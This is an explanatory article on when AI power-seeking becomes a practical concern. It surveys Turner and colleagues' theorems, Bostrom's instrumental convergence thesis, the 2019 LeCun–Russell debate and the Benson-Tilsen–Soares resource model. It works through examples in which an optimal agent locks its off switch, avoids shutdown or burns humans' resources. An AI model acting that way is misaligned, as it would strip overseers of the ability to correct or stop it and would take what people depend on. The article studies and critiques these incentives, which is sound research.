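# When AI power-seeking becomes a practical concern: what theorems about optimal policies say, and what forecasts must add

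## What is AI power-seeking, and why is "when" a separate question from "whether"?

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking means choosing actions that increase an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent is anything that observes a situation and acts on it, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a person. Gaining power in this sense need not harm anyone. Money is a form of power because it helps with most projects, and a person in handcuffs has little power because most projects become harder. People who worry about AI have in mind a narrower kind, power over humans, which a system would have if nobody could correct it or switch it off any longer, or if it controlled resources people depend on.

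The worry about AI power-seeking rests on the argument that a system with almost any goal will do better if it keeps running and has more resources, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources even if nobody asked it to. Critics reply that this attributes human instincts to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues formalised the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) and proved that it holds for most goals in many simplified environments. They added that they "make no claims about when" such behaviour could become plausible on a large scale. We need quite different evidence to determine whether an ideal agent has reason to seek power and to predict when a real one might cause trouble.

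### A robot, an errand and an off switch

The mathematics starts from a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Each state is a complete description of the situation, and only the current state and action affect what follows. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's plain-language companion to the paper, uses Pac-Man as an example. The state is the game screen, and how the player got there makes no difference to what happens next.

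A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent's score is the sum of the numbers it collects, with later ones counting for less. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly their weight shrinks. At γ = 0.5, reward one step away counts half and reward two steps away counts a quarter. When γ is near 1, reward far in the future counts almost as much as reward now. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score.

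Suppose an office robot stands ten steps from the desk where it must deliver a coffee. Arriving earns a reward of 1, once. Every other state earns 0, including "off", from which the robot never returns. At each step there is a 1 per cent chance that a passer-by switches the robot off. The robot can also spend one step, at no risk, locking its own off switch. With γ = 0.95, a robot that sets straight off can expect

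$$0.95^{10} \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.541,$$

while one that locks the switch first arrives a step late but with certainty, and can expect

$$0.95^{11} \approx 0.569.$$

The optimal policy locks the switch. Survival appears nowhere in the reward function; it matters only because a robot that is off delivers nothing.

The better choice also depends on the numbers. If the errand takes only one step, setting straight off is better, by 0.94 to 0.90. For an errand of n steps with a risk p at each, locking the switch is better exactly when γ > (1 − p)ⁿ. So the same machine with the same goal can have a reason to interfere with its off switch only when the job is long enough.

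Real systems rarely contain a solved problem of this kind. In reinforcement learning, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe it in *Artificial Intelligence*, the system attempts a task without the designer specifying how to do it, a reward signal scores the attempt, and training modifies the system so that it does better next time. The resulting policy may be far from optimal. The reward may also not match what the designer intended. One system that earned points in a boat-racing game ended up steering in circles to collect more of them, and never won the race.

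### Instrumental convergence

The argument about survival and resources is older than the theorems. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 presentation, applies this to a chess-playing robot. Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, however it was built. If such a system can modify itself, it has reason to remove its own inconsistencies, because they waste its resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles. Omohundro concludes that the system will end up behaving like the rational actor of economic theory, maximising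 a fixed measure of what it values.

The chess robot will also protect its goal from alteration, since a robot with some other goal would play less chess. It will resist being turned off, and it will try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, with no built-in concern for whom this hurts. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the shutdown argument to the point that a machine whose goal is good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off.

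In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis and worded it more carefully. According to the thesis, some intermediate aims would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge, because an agent can pursue an aim for instrumental reasons without one, as most people do when they fill in a tax return.

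Bostrom's qualifications are more relevant to timing than the thesis itself. Agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily, or that face rivals of similar strength, may not find those resources worth pursuing. The striking cases in the paper, such as a machine that colonises space to secure its goal, involve a superintelligence with no serious opposition. For a weaker agent, how much power is worth seeking depends on what it can do and who opposes it. Bales and colleagues also take up a point from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that an aim could be useful for most conceivable goals but useless for the particular goals that developers end up producing in future systems.

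### The 2019 debate

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 essay in Scientific American by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, argues against expecting AI to seek power. According to the essay, people conflate intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution, but AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. The essay gives orangutans as an example of intelligence without that drive, since they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance.

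*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves a public argument that followed on Facebook. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered with an MDP much like the one above, but simpler. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human has some probability, "however small", of switching it off, and a button disables the human. The optimal policy presses the button, even though the model includes no hatred or survival instinct. That is correct as long as pressing the button doesn't delay or reduce the reward. If pressing it takes a step and later reward counts for less, a small enough risk of being switched off doesn't justify the delay, as the one-step errand showed.

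Zador objected that pressing the button would be a poor plan in the real world, since humans might retaliate or build protector robots. Russell replied that this changed the problem, and that the policy was optimal in the MDP as stated. In the ten-step example, the optimal policy would leave the switch alone if locking it carried more than about a 5 per cent risk that someone would destroy the robot in response. Russell had shown that the conclusion needs no human-like motives, but Zador was right to ask whether the assumptions describe any situation a robot would meet.

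LeCun's main reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, much as one would have to be stupid to build a car without brakes. Such a term works for the coffee robot, since a one-off penalty of 0.03 for locking the switch is enough to make the robot leave it alone. But it is hard to know which penalties to write. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there are too many caveats to add each one explicitly, and Russell noted that Facebook itself had maximised clicks for years, then stopped because that was the wrong objective. LeCun drew the opposite lesson, that Facebook had noticed the bad effects and corrected them, and argued that machines should be easier to correct than people because engineers can change their objectives directly.

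LeCun also observed that the robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once the coffee has arrived, and the same is true in the MDP. Bostrom had already addressed this point with an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If the agent can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, and it loses nothing by checking, it always has some use for more resources with which to check again. A limited goal therefore removes the incentive only when the agent can regard the job as finished, or when continuing carries a penalty.

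Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, tried to sum up the dispute as one about whether people can handle misaligned objectives, and suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of a fix where Russell was not. The last part of the exchange was about time. LeCun wrote that until there was some visible path to autonomous systems of non-trivial intelligence, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell answered that nobody needs to know how a future system will achieve its objective to see that a fixed objective plus greater ability is a bad plan. LeCun replied that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous, because developers trained the systems in advance and the systems then carried out their task without regard to the objective. That claim was about the systems of 2019, and it could become false without anyone finding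 an error in Russell's mathematics.

Turner's *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* argues that the whole exchange was confused. It says that, given a fixed environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective, the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or how likely a system is to learn to seek it. The paper by Turner and colleagues addresses the first question. It cites LeCun and Zador's essay among the sources that attribute the worry to anthropomorphism, but traces the tendency to seek power to the structure of the environment.

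### Incentive, disposition and opportunity

An agent has an *incentive* to seek power when power would serve its goal. It has a *disposition* to seek power when it tends to act on that incentive. It has an *opportunity* when it has the ability and the access to succeed. The coffee robot has the incentive, by the calculation above. Whether a real robot would be disposed to lock its switch depends on its training. If no one touched the switch during a thousand practice errands, it may have learned nothing about switches. And if the lock is behind a panel it cannot open, it lacks the opportunity, so its disposition makes little difference to the outcome.

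Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's own formulation moves from an incentive to seek power to a disposition to seek it. Thorstad separates two claims: Goal Realization, that power would help an agent reach its goals, and Goal Pursuit, that agents will pursue power. Goal Pursuit is harder to establish because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, out of regard for other people, fairness and the law. The example shows that an agent with an incentive to seek power won't necessarily seek it, but whether trained systems have scruples like Thorstad's has to be settled by evidence about those systems. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the risk seriously, agrees that an incentive arising from one part of a system's motivations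 is not enough to conclude that it will seek power, because that depends on how all its motivations and options weigh up together. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

An AI system's opportunity to gain power depends partly on its skill and partly on what people do. Bales and colleagues describe three ways AI systems might come to hold great power. The systems might far exceed human ability at relevant tasks, they might gain power through sheer numbers because software is easy to copy, or humans might hand them power because they are useful, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. The third way doesn't require superhuman intelligence, since people only have to decide to deploy the systems.

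The three conditions also interact, since an agent has little reason to attempt what is bound to fail. Official assessments still treat ability and tendency separately. They deal with "loss of control", the broader situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says this requires systems to have capabilities that could undermine human control and to use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "propensities" to mean how often and why systems use such capabilities.

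A theorem about incentives relates a reward function, a discount rate and a set of available actions to the policy that scores best, but it doesn't include calendar dates. To estimate when power-seeking will occur, forecasters also need evidence about when real systems will have the dispositions and opportunities to act on those incentives.

AI power-seeking becomes a *practical concern* when incentive, disposition and opportunity are all likely enough, in systems that are in use or soon will be, to change what developers or governments should do. The threshold depends on the measure. A small probability of serious harm can justify a test before release, which takes relatively little effort, but keeping a valuable system off the market requires a stronger case. Governments have already adopted some of the less demanding measures. California's Senate Bill 53, according to *The Loss of Control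 Playbook* (2025), counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes it as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate. The threshold for stricter measures is much less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is difficult to assess when a model would be likely enough to undermine control to warrant mandatory mitigation. It also warns that even with agreed thresholds, it may be hard to tell when a system has crossed one, because capabilities can combine in ways that researchers do not yet understand well.

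## What do the theorems about optimal policies prove?

The coffee robot's calculation covered one errand, one discount rate and one risk of shutdown. Omohundro and Bostrom had made the much broader claim that agents with almost any goal have reason to stay on and gather resources. Proving such a claim requires a way to measure how many options a state offers and a way to count goals when there are infinitely many. Turner and colleagues supplied both for finite MDPs in the version of their paper published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

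### A world with eight states

The paper's running example is a small world in which an agent begins in a start state with three possible moves. One leads to "off", which the agent can never leave. The other two lead through doorways into separate rooms. The left-hand room has two spots, Left 1 and Left 2, and the right-hand room has Right 1 and Right 2. The agent cannot go back to the start or change rooms. In the right-hand room, it can stay on either spot indefinitely or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay on Left 1, but from Left 2 it has to move straight back to Left 1.

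Nothing in this world carries a reward yet. Turner and colleagues fix the layout, then ask what optimal policies look like as the reward function varies. They describe the agent's options with *visit distributions*. A visit distribution records, for one policy π and one starting state s, how much discounted time the agent spends in each state:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

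Here **e** with subscript sₜ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at time t and a 0 for every other state. At γ = 0.5 the entries of any visit distribution add up to 2, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Starting from off, there is only one visit distribution, with an entry of 2 for off. Starting from Left 1, there are two, because the agent can stay, which gives 2 for Left 1, or alternate with Left 2, which gives 4/3 for Left 1 and 2/3 for Left 2. Starting from Right 1, there are three, because the agent can stay, alternate with Right 2, or move to Right 2 and stay there.

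A policy's score is the sum of the time it spends in each state multiplied by that state's reward. Some visit distributions can never score higher than all the others, whatever the rewards are. For instance, alternating between Right 1 and Right 2 cannot beat staying in whichever has the higher reward. The paper calls such distributions "dominated" and excludes them where it can.

### POWER as average optimal value

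Reward functions stand in for goals here, so the paper measures a state's power by how well an ideal agent would do from there, averaged over many of them. For a distribution 𝒟 of reward functions, this measure, called POWER, is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

V* is the highest expected discounted score any policy can get from s under reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent gets that reward no matter what it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

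Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that is off collects the reward for off at every later step, so the POWER of off is the average of one draw, 1/2. From Right 1 the agent can move to whichever of the two spots pays more and stay there, so the POWER of Right 1 is the average of the larger of two draws. The larger draw is below x only if both are, which has probability x², and so its average is

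$$\int_0^1 x\cdot 2x\,dx=\frac{2}{3}.$$

The POWER of Left 1 lies in between. On odd-numbered steps the agent can collect the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3. On even-numbered steps it has to return to Left 1, where the reward averages 1/2. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so the POWER of Left 1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). That is about 0.61 at γ = 0.5, and it falls towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1. An agent that cares only about the next step has as much POWER at Left 1 as at Right 1, because it gives no weight to the later steps when it has to return.

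As one would hope, off has the lowest POWER and the right-hand room has the highest. But this order depends on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution puts all its probability on a reward function that gives 1 in off and 0 everywhere else, off has the maximum POWER of 1 and Right 1 has a POWER of 0, so a theorem about nearly all goals can't rely on one convenient choice of distribution.

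### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues deal with this by shuffling. They take a reward function and reassign its numbers to the states in every possible way, and the resulting family is its *orbit*. They can shuffle a distribution over reward functions in the same way. A quantity f₁ is then at least f₂ "for most" reward functions, written f₁ ≥ₘₒₛₜ f₂, when every orbit satisfies

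$$\#\{\text{members with } f_1>f_2\}\;\ge\;\#\{\text{members with } f_1<f_2\}.$$

This condition is much weaker than the word "most" suggests. A reward function that gives 1 in a single state of the eight-state world and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of eight members. The best move from the start is off for one of them, left for three, and right for three. The last gives a reward only in the start state, so it favors no move. Left and right tie at three each, and a tie is enough for the relation to hold.

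There are 28 ways to give two states a reward of 1 each. At γ = 0.9, going right is the only best move in 10 of them, going left in 8 and going off in 7, and left and right tie for best in the other 3. Right therefore beats left "for most" members of this orbit, by 10 to 8. The relation guarantees only that at least half the members of each orbit agree with the inequality, counting ties as agreement.

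However, the claim has to hold in every orbit, so nobody can avoid it by choosing an unusual starting distribution. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, as in the uniform case above, shuffling them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has a single member and the inequality holds for that distribution.

### Keeping options open

The first main result, Proposition 6.9, compares two actions, a and a′, that an agent could take in a state s. F(a) is the set of visit distributions available to an agent that takes a in s, and F(a′) is the set available if it takes a′. F(a) *contains a copy* of F(a′) if some swap of pairs of states turns every distribution in F(a′) into one in F(a). In the eight-state world, swapping the two doorways with each other, Left 1 with Right 1, and Left 2 with Right 2 turns every plan for the left-hand room into a possible plan for the right-hand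 room. The reverse fails, because settling on Right 2 has no counterpart on the left.

If F(a) contains a copy of F(a′), two conclusions follow at every discount rate from 0 to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{POWER}(s_a,\gamma)\right]\ge_{\text{most}}\mathbb{E}\left[\text{POWER}(s_{a'},\gamma)\right]$$

$$\mathbb{P}(s,a,\gamma)\ge_{\text{most}}\mathbb{P}(s,a',\gamma)$$

Here sₐ is the state that follows a, and ℙ(s, a, γ) is the probability that a is optimal in s. The line about POWER requires that a′ never leads back to s. The line about optimality requires that the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them, or an equivalent action, in s.

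The proof pairs each reward function that favours left with one that favours right. If a reward function makes left strictly better than right, swapping the rewards of the paired states makes right strictly better than left. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so those that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right.

On the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of ringing a friend before going to the shops. You can ask for a lift or say you hate them. After the insult, you can still do everything you could have done otherwise, except get the lift. The paper applies the same reasoning to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase, and suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away. Many reward functions don't depend on the vase at all. If breaking it doesn't hinder the robot, then breaking it and leaving it intact are equally good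 under those reward functions.

### Why agents that maximise average reward avoid shutdown

Proposition 6.9 is hard to use because the copy has to match in timing as well as destinations. If the left-hand doorway were one step longer than the right-hand one, the match could fail. Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem by considering an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an endless run, which the paper treats as the case γ = 1. That average depends only on where the agent settles.

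In place of visit distributions the theorem uses *recurrent state distributions*, which give the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. From the start state there are six. The agent can spend all its time in off, Left 1, Right 1 or Right 2, or divide its time equally between the two spots in either room. Let D and D′ be two sets of these long-run outcomes. If D contains a copy of D′, and the other non-dominated outcomes use none of the states that appear in D or D′, then

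$$\mathbb{P}(D,\text{average})\ge_{\text{most}}\mathbb{P}(D',\text{average}),$$

where each side is the probability that some outcome in the set gives the highest average reward.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single resting place. Let x be a state where the agent can stay for ever, and suppose that it can also reach, and stay in, at least one other such state. Then

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{all long-run outcomes except } x)\ge_{\text{most}}\mathbb{P}(x).$$

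If the agent can reach a third such state, the reverse relation fails, so the inequality is strict in at least some orbits.

Shutdown avoidance follows from the corollary when x is the off state. An agent that enters off can never leave, so an agent that is to settle elsewhere has to avoid off altogether. This argument relies only on the fact that off is one of several outcomes and cannot be undone. By contrast, an agent can pass through an ordinary resting place, such as a spot in the middle of a room where a robot might idle, and settle elsewhere later. For that spot, the corollary implies only that the robot tends not to stay.

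The strength of the tendency depends on the number of alternatives. In the eight-state world with uniform rewards, entering the off state is the best choice for an average-reward agent slightly less than a quarter of the time. The agent can settle in four places, including off, each equally likely to have the highest reward of the four, and alternating in the left-hand room is occasionally better than settling in any of them. With a thousand places to settle, off would be best at most one time in a thousand.

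The paper's results for infinitely patient agents (γ = 1) extend only partly to agents that are merely very patient. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The paper leaves the corresponding proof for the probability that an action is optimal to later work. The corollary does not cover the coffee robot, whose γ is 0.95.

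### Pac-Man without the score

Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary in a larger environment, Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but discarding its usual score. In their example, a ghost is immediately to Pac-Man's left, so moving left is fatal, and the game then stays forever in a "game over" state that displays the final board. Other moves can still lead to thousands of long-run outcomes.

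Suppose a reward function gives the most reward to the board that follows immediate death. If we swap that board's reward with the reward for the final board of a game lost on level 53, the new reward function favours staying alive. Every reward function that favours immediate death has such a counterpart, and survival leads to many more outcomes that can be used in the swap. Average-optimal policies therefore tend not to move left into immediate death, even though hardly any of the reward functions resemble the game's real score.

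Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if the game always ended on the same screen, whatever the player did. Turner agreed that the result would disappear, and that average-optimal policies would then have no particular tendency to stay alive. If all deaths lead to the same state, dying now and dying on level 53 give the same average reward over an endless run. Whether the corollary predicts survival therefore depends on how the modeller represents the final screen, which seems odd. Filan suggested that such farsighted agents were then a bad model of how smart agents would behave. Turner agreed, and suggested looking instead at agents with γ high but below 1, which still give a little weight to what happens along the way.

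### When seeking POWER is a detour

POWER is defined as an average of optimal values, but this doesn't guarantee that optimal agents seek it. The paper proves this with a counterexample in which an agent can go north or north-east from one state. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and north-east to a state with POWER 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability 1/3 and going north-east with probability 2/3.

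*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (2019), a post Turner published as TurnTrout, illustrates this structure with a choice between schools. College lets you choose between two careers, and trade school leads to a third. You can still go to college after trade school, so trade school gives you access to all three careers. If each career's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the best of two. But if each career is equally likely to suit you best, the best one requires college two times out of three, and going to trade school first would only delay you.

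POWER is an average, so it goes up whenever an extra option raises the best available reward for some goals. The probability that an action is optimal depends on how many goals it is optimal for, and an extra option doesn't change which action is optimal for a goal it doesn't help achieve. Turner wrote the post as a correction after two other researchers, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, pointed out that he had read too much into an earlier theorem. He conceded that the example ruled out any theorem that agents always head for the states with the most power, because where an agent should go depends on where it starts.

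The two measures agree at what the paper calls a fork in the road. If two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other, then the action with the larger set tends both to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. The choice between shutting down and staying on is a fork, because no other outcome can be reached after shutdown. The choice between trade school and college is not, because someone who goes to trade school can still reach the careers that college leads to.

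### Which environments qualify

According to the paper's abstract, certain environmental symmetries exist "in many environments in which the agent can be shut down or ...". A reader who went through the proofs in detail disputed this in a long exchange with Turner in forum comments, objecting mainly that the theorems almost never apply when the environment is random and may not apply where actions are reversible.

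Randomness is a problem because a copy has to match exactly, including its probabilities. Consider a version of Pac-Man where one ghost moves at random and the final board shows where every ghost was. If Pac-Man walks into a ghost right away, the game is certain to end with one particular board. If he survives, no strategy can guarantee any particular final board, because the random ghost's position depends on chance. So no outcome of surviving is a copy of the certain outcome of dying, and the corollary does not apply.

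The requirement in Proposition 6.9 is partly a technicality. On AXRP, Turner called it "pretty delicate" but suspected that changing one probability by 0.0001 would weaken the conclusions only slightly. That seems right for small disturbances, but large amounts of randomness can remove the reason to survive. Suppose that survival led to an even lottery over a thousand final boards, and that the player had no influence over the result. If the reward for each outcome were drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, immediate death would be the better choice half the time, because its reward is as likely to be above the average reward of the thousand boards as below it. On this argument, the number of possible futures does not matter by itself, and an agent has reason to survive only to the extent that survival lets it influence which future comes about.

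Early in the paper, Turner and colleagues write that "our theorems apply to stochastic environments", which is true in that their definitions cover chance and some random environments meet the conditions. But near the end they acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the similarity requirement of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy. They also describe the symmetries behind Proposition 6.9 as "hard-to-satisfy". So the critic was right that someone who read only the abstract would expect the results to cover more than they do. Turner agreed in the exchange that the paper needed to explain more clearly when the theorems apply.

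The critic illustrated the second objection with a car on a one-way street, which can wait or drive on but never reverse. Suppose the street has four places to stop, the last of which stands for shutdown. If rewards are uniform and the agent has nearly unlimited patience, waiting at the first place keeps more POWER (4/5) than driving on (3/4). But driving on is optimal three times out of four, because the best place is usually further ahead. The two actions do not form a fork, because a car that waits can still drive on later.

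This is a sound objection to the general claim that optimal agents seek POWER at every step, but it weakens the result about shutdown less. Corollary 6.14 has no condition about reversible moves, and it holds on the one-way street, where only one agent in four ends up at the last place. It requires only that the agent can be sure of reaching and staying in some state other than off. Agents may move towards shutdown for a while, as the car does, and still tend to stop before they get there.

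The theorems also leave many pairs of actions unranked, because they apply only when one side contains a copy of the other. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) identifies a similar limit using a different formal framework. It finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal to some degree under several definitions, but proves that no such goal can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, knowing that power is useful for most goals does not help predict what the agent will do.

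### Limits the paper states

The theorems cover finite models in which the agent always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partly observable. The theorems also assume that the agent finds an optimal policy, but learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal, even when they outperform people.

An appendix to the paper shows how much this last assumption can matter. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. The appendix imagines an agent with an astronomically large number of actions, only two of which lead to two particular outcomes. Both outcomes count toward the agent's POWER, although it would almost certainly never find the actions that lead to them. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the policies that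 an agent knows how to compute, and by that version the agent should sometimes head in the opposite direction. They expected their main conclusions to carry over to imperfect agents but did not prove it in this paper. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to decision procedures that are "retargetable", meaning roughly that a change of goal can redirect them.

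Counting permutations also weights them equally. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others to occur in practice, and in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorems don't cover how often designers succeed. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises this as one of several objections to the counting argument.

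### From options to resources

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They do not prove that an agent that keeps its options open will also take what humans need, and they say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER disempowers others. Thorstad points out that their paper gives no extended argument that an agent that avoids shutdown will also accumulate resources. In his thesis, Turner goes further and predicts, but does not prove, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

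An earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), does contain a proof about resources. It models a universe divided into separate regions. At each step, an agent allocates resources to the regions and acts in each one, and some actions yield more resources than they use. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it follows the best available strategy.

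The theorems mainly concern what happens to a region that the agent doesn't care about, such as the one where humans live. Let u be the highest utility the agent could achieve elsewhere without that region's resources. If the agent can extract resources there without a permanent loss of resources, and could use them to achieve more than u, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. A further theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. If Δ is the most that the region's state can change the agent's utility, the result still holds as long as the extra resources allow the agent to achieve more than u + Δ elsewhere.

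Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It gains a unit of energy by burning a bit, which destroys the bit, and uses a unit to flip a 0 to a 1. Suppose the humans' region reads 111, another region reads 000, and the agent values only the second. It burns all three of the humans' bits and uses the energy to turn 000 into 111. If it valued the humans' region more than the other, it would leave those three bits alone because they are already 1s. If the humans had preferred some 0s, it would have changed or burned nearly all of those.

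Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial. Much of the conclusion is in the assumptions, since the model includes resources that can only expand what the agent is able to do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also notes how specific the assumptions are, with their discrete regions and special rules for how resources grow. To apply the result to Earth, one also has to argue that taking its resources would be worth the effort. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that it would, because each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, but the theorems do not establish this claim about the planet and what a powerful machine could do.

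Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model handles shutdown less naturally, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model needs a special rule for the agent's death. The agent also knows the consequences of everything it does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect that a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates this ideal would also strip a region of its resources, if it could work out how. But they say that their model "is not suited for analyzing the conditions under which a given bounded agent" would start to do this.

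## Do the results hold for agents that are trained and imperfect?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the 2021 theorems' requirement that an agent find an optimal policy. It requires only that the decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that a change of input can redirect it. Even some procedures without a goal qualify.

### Three endings for Pac-Man

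Take Pac-Man again, with the ghost right beside him, and allow only three endings. He dies at once, or he survives and finishes with a cherry, or he survives and finishes with an apple. Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 10 to death, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, and picks the ending with the highest number. It picks death. If we swap the numbers for death and the cherry, it goes for the cherry, and if we swap those for death and the apple, it goes for the apple. There are six ways to assign the three numbers:

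| Death | Cherry | Apple | The agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Two of the six favour death. Swapping death with one fruit or the other turns each of these into two that favour survival. The four results are all different, so four of the six favour survival.

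The same kind of count works for procedures that don't maximise utility. Let θ be the input to a decision procedure, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an ending from the set A. Suppose A contains only death, and B contains the cherry and the apple. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some fixed permutation of the input turns every θ for which it favours A into one for which it favours B. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1. Swapping 1 with any other number redirects it, so it is retargetable, even though the number has nothing to do with how good the endings are. A procedure that ignores its input and picks one of the three endings at random is also retargetable, because it never favours death. A procedure that always picks death isn't retargetable, because no permutation of the input changes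 its choice.

The random procedure survives two times out of three because two of the three endings involve survival, so it is a stretch to call this "seeking" power. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli also distinguish picking an ending at random from acting at random, much as driving to a random destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random. If the buttons were pressed at random, Pac-Man might easily walk into the ghost. So even the random procedure needs the skill to bring about whichever ending it picks, and for a real agent that skill may be the hard part.

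Theorem 3.6 makes the count general. Suppose there are n permutations with three properties. Each one turns any input that favours A into one that favours B, each produces an input that the procedure allows, and no two of the results ever coincide. Then, in every orbit,

$$\#\{\theta : p(B\mid\theta)>p(A\mid\theta)\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta : p(B\mid\theta)<p(A\mid\theta)\}.$$

Each input that favours A yields n inputs that favour B, and the third property ensures that none of these is counted twice, so at least n times as many inputs favour B as favour A. With n = 1, this is the "for most" relation from the 2021 paper. In the Pac-Man table, n is 2. If n were 99, at least 99 of every 100 inputs that led to a preference would favour B.

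The theorem doesn't depend on how the procedure works internally, so it can cover a whole training run. The input θ is then the reward function, and p(A | θ) is the probability that training produces an agent that ends up in A. But someone still has to show that the training process is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for a simple learner that chooses among five moves. It tries them for a fixed number of rounds, usually repeating the one that looks best so far and sometimes picking at random. Then it settles on the move with the highest estimated reward. In a short run, it may never try the best move. Even so, if B contains four of the moves and A contains one, at least four times as many permutations of the rewards favour B as favour A.

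This proof covers an imperfect learner, but the learner's task ends after a single move. For methods that approach an optimal policy gradually, Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the tendency appears after some finite amount of computation. They do not currently see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple, avoiding traps and collecting keys and other items. The game is known to be hard for learning algorithms because it rarely gives points. Turner and Tadepalli consider whether an agent will leave the first room. Leaving lets the agent reach more of the game, so it counts as seeking power in their sense.

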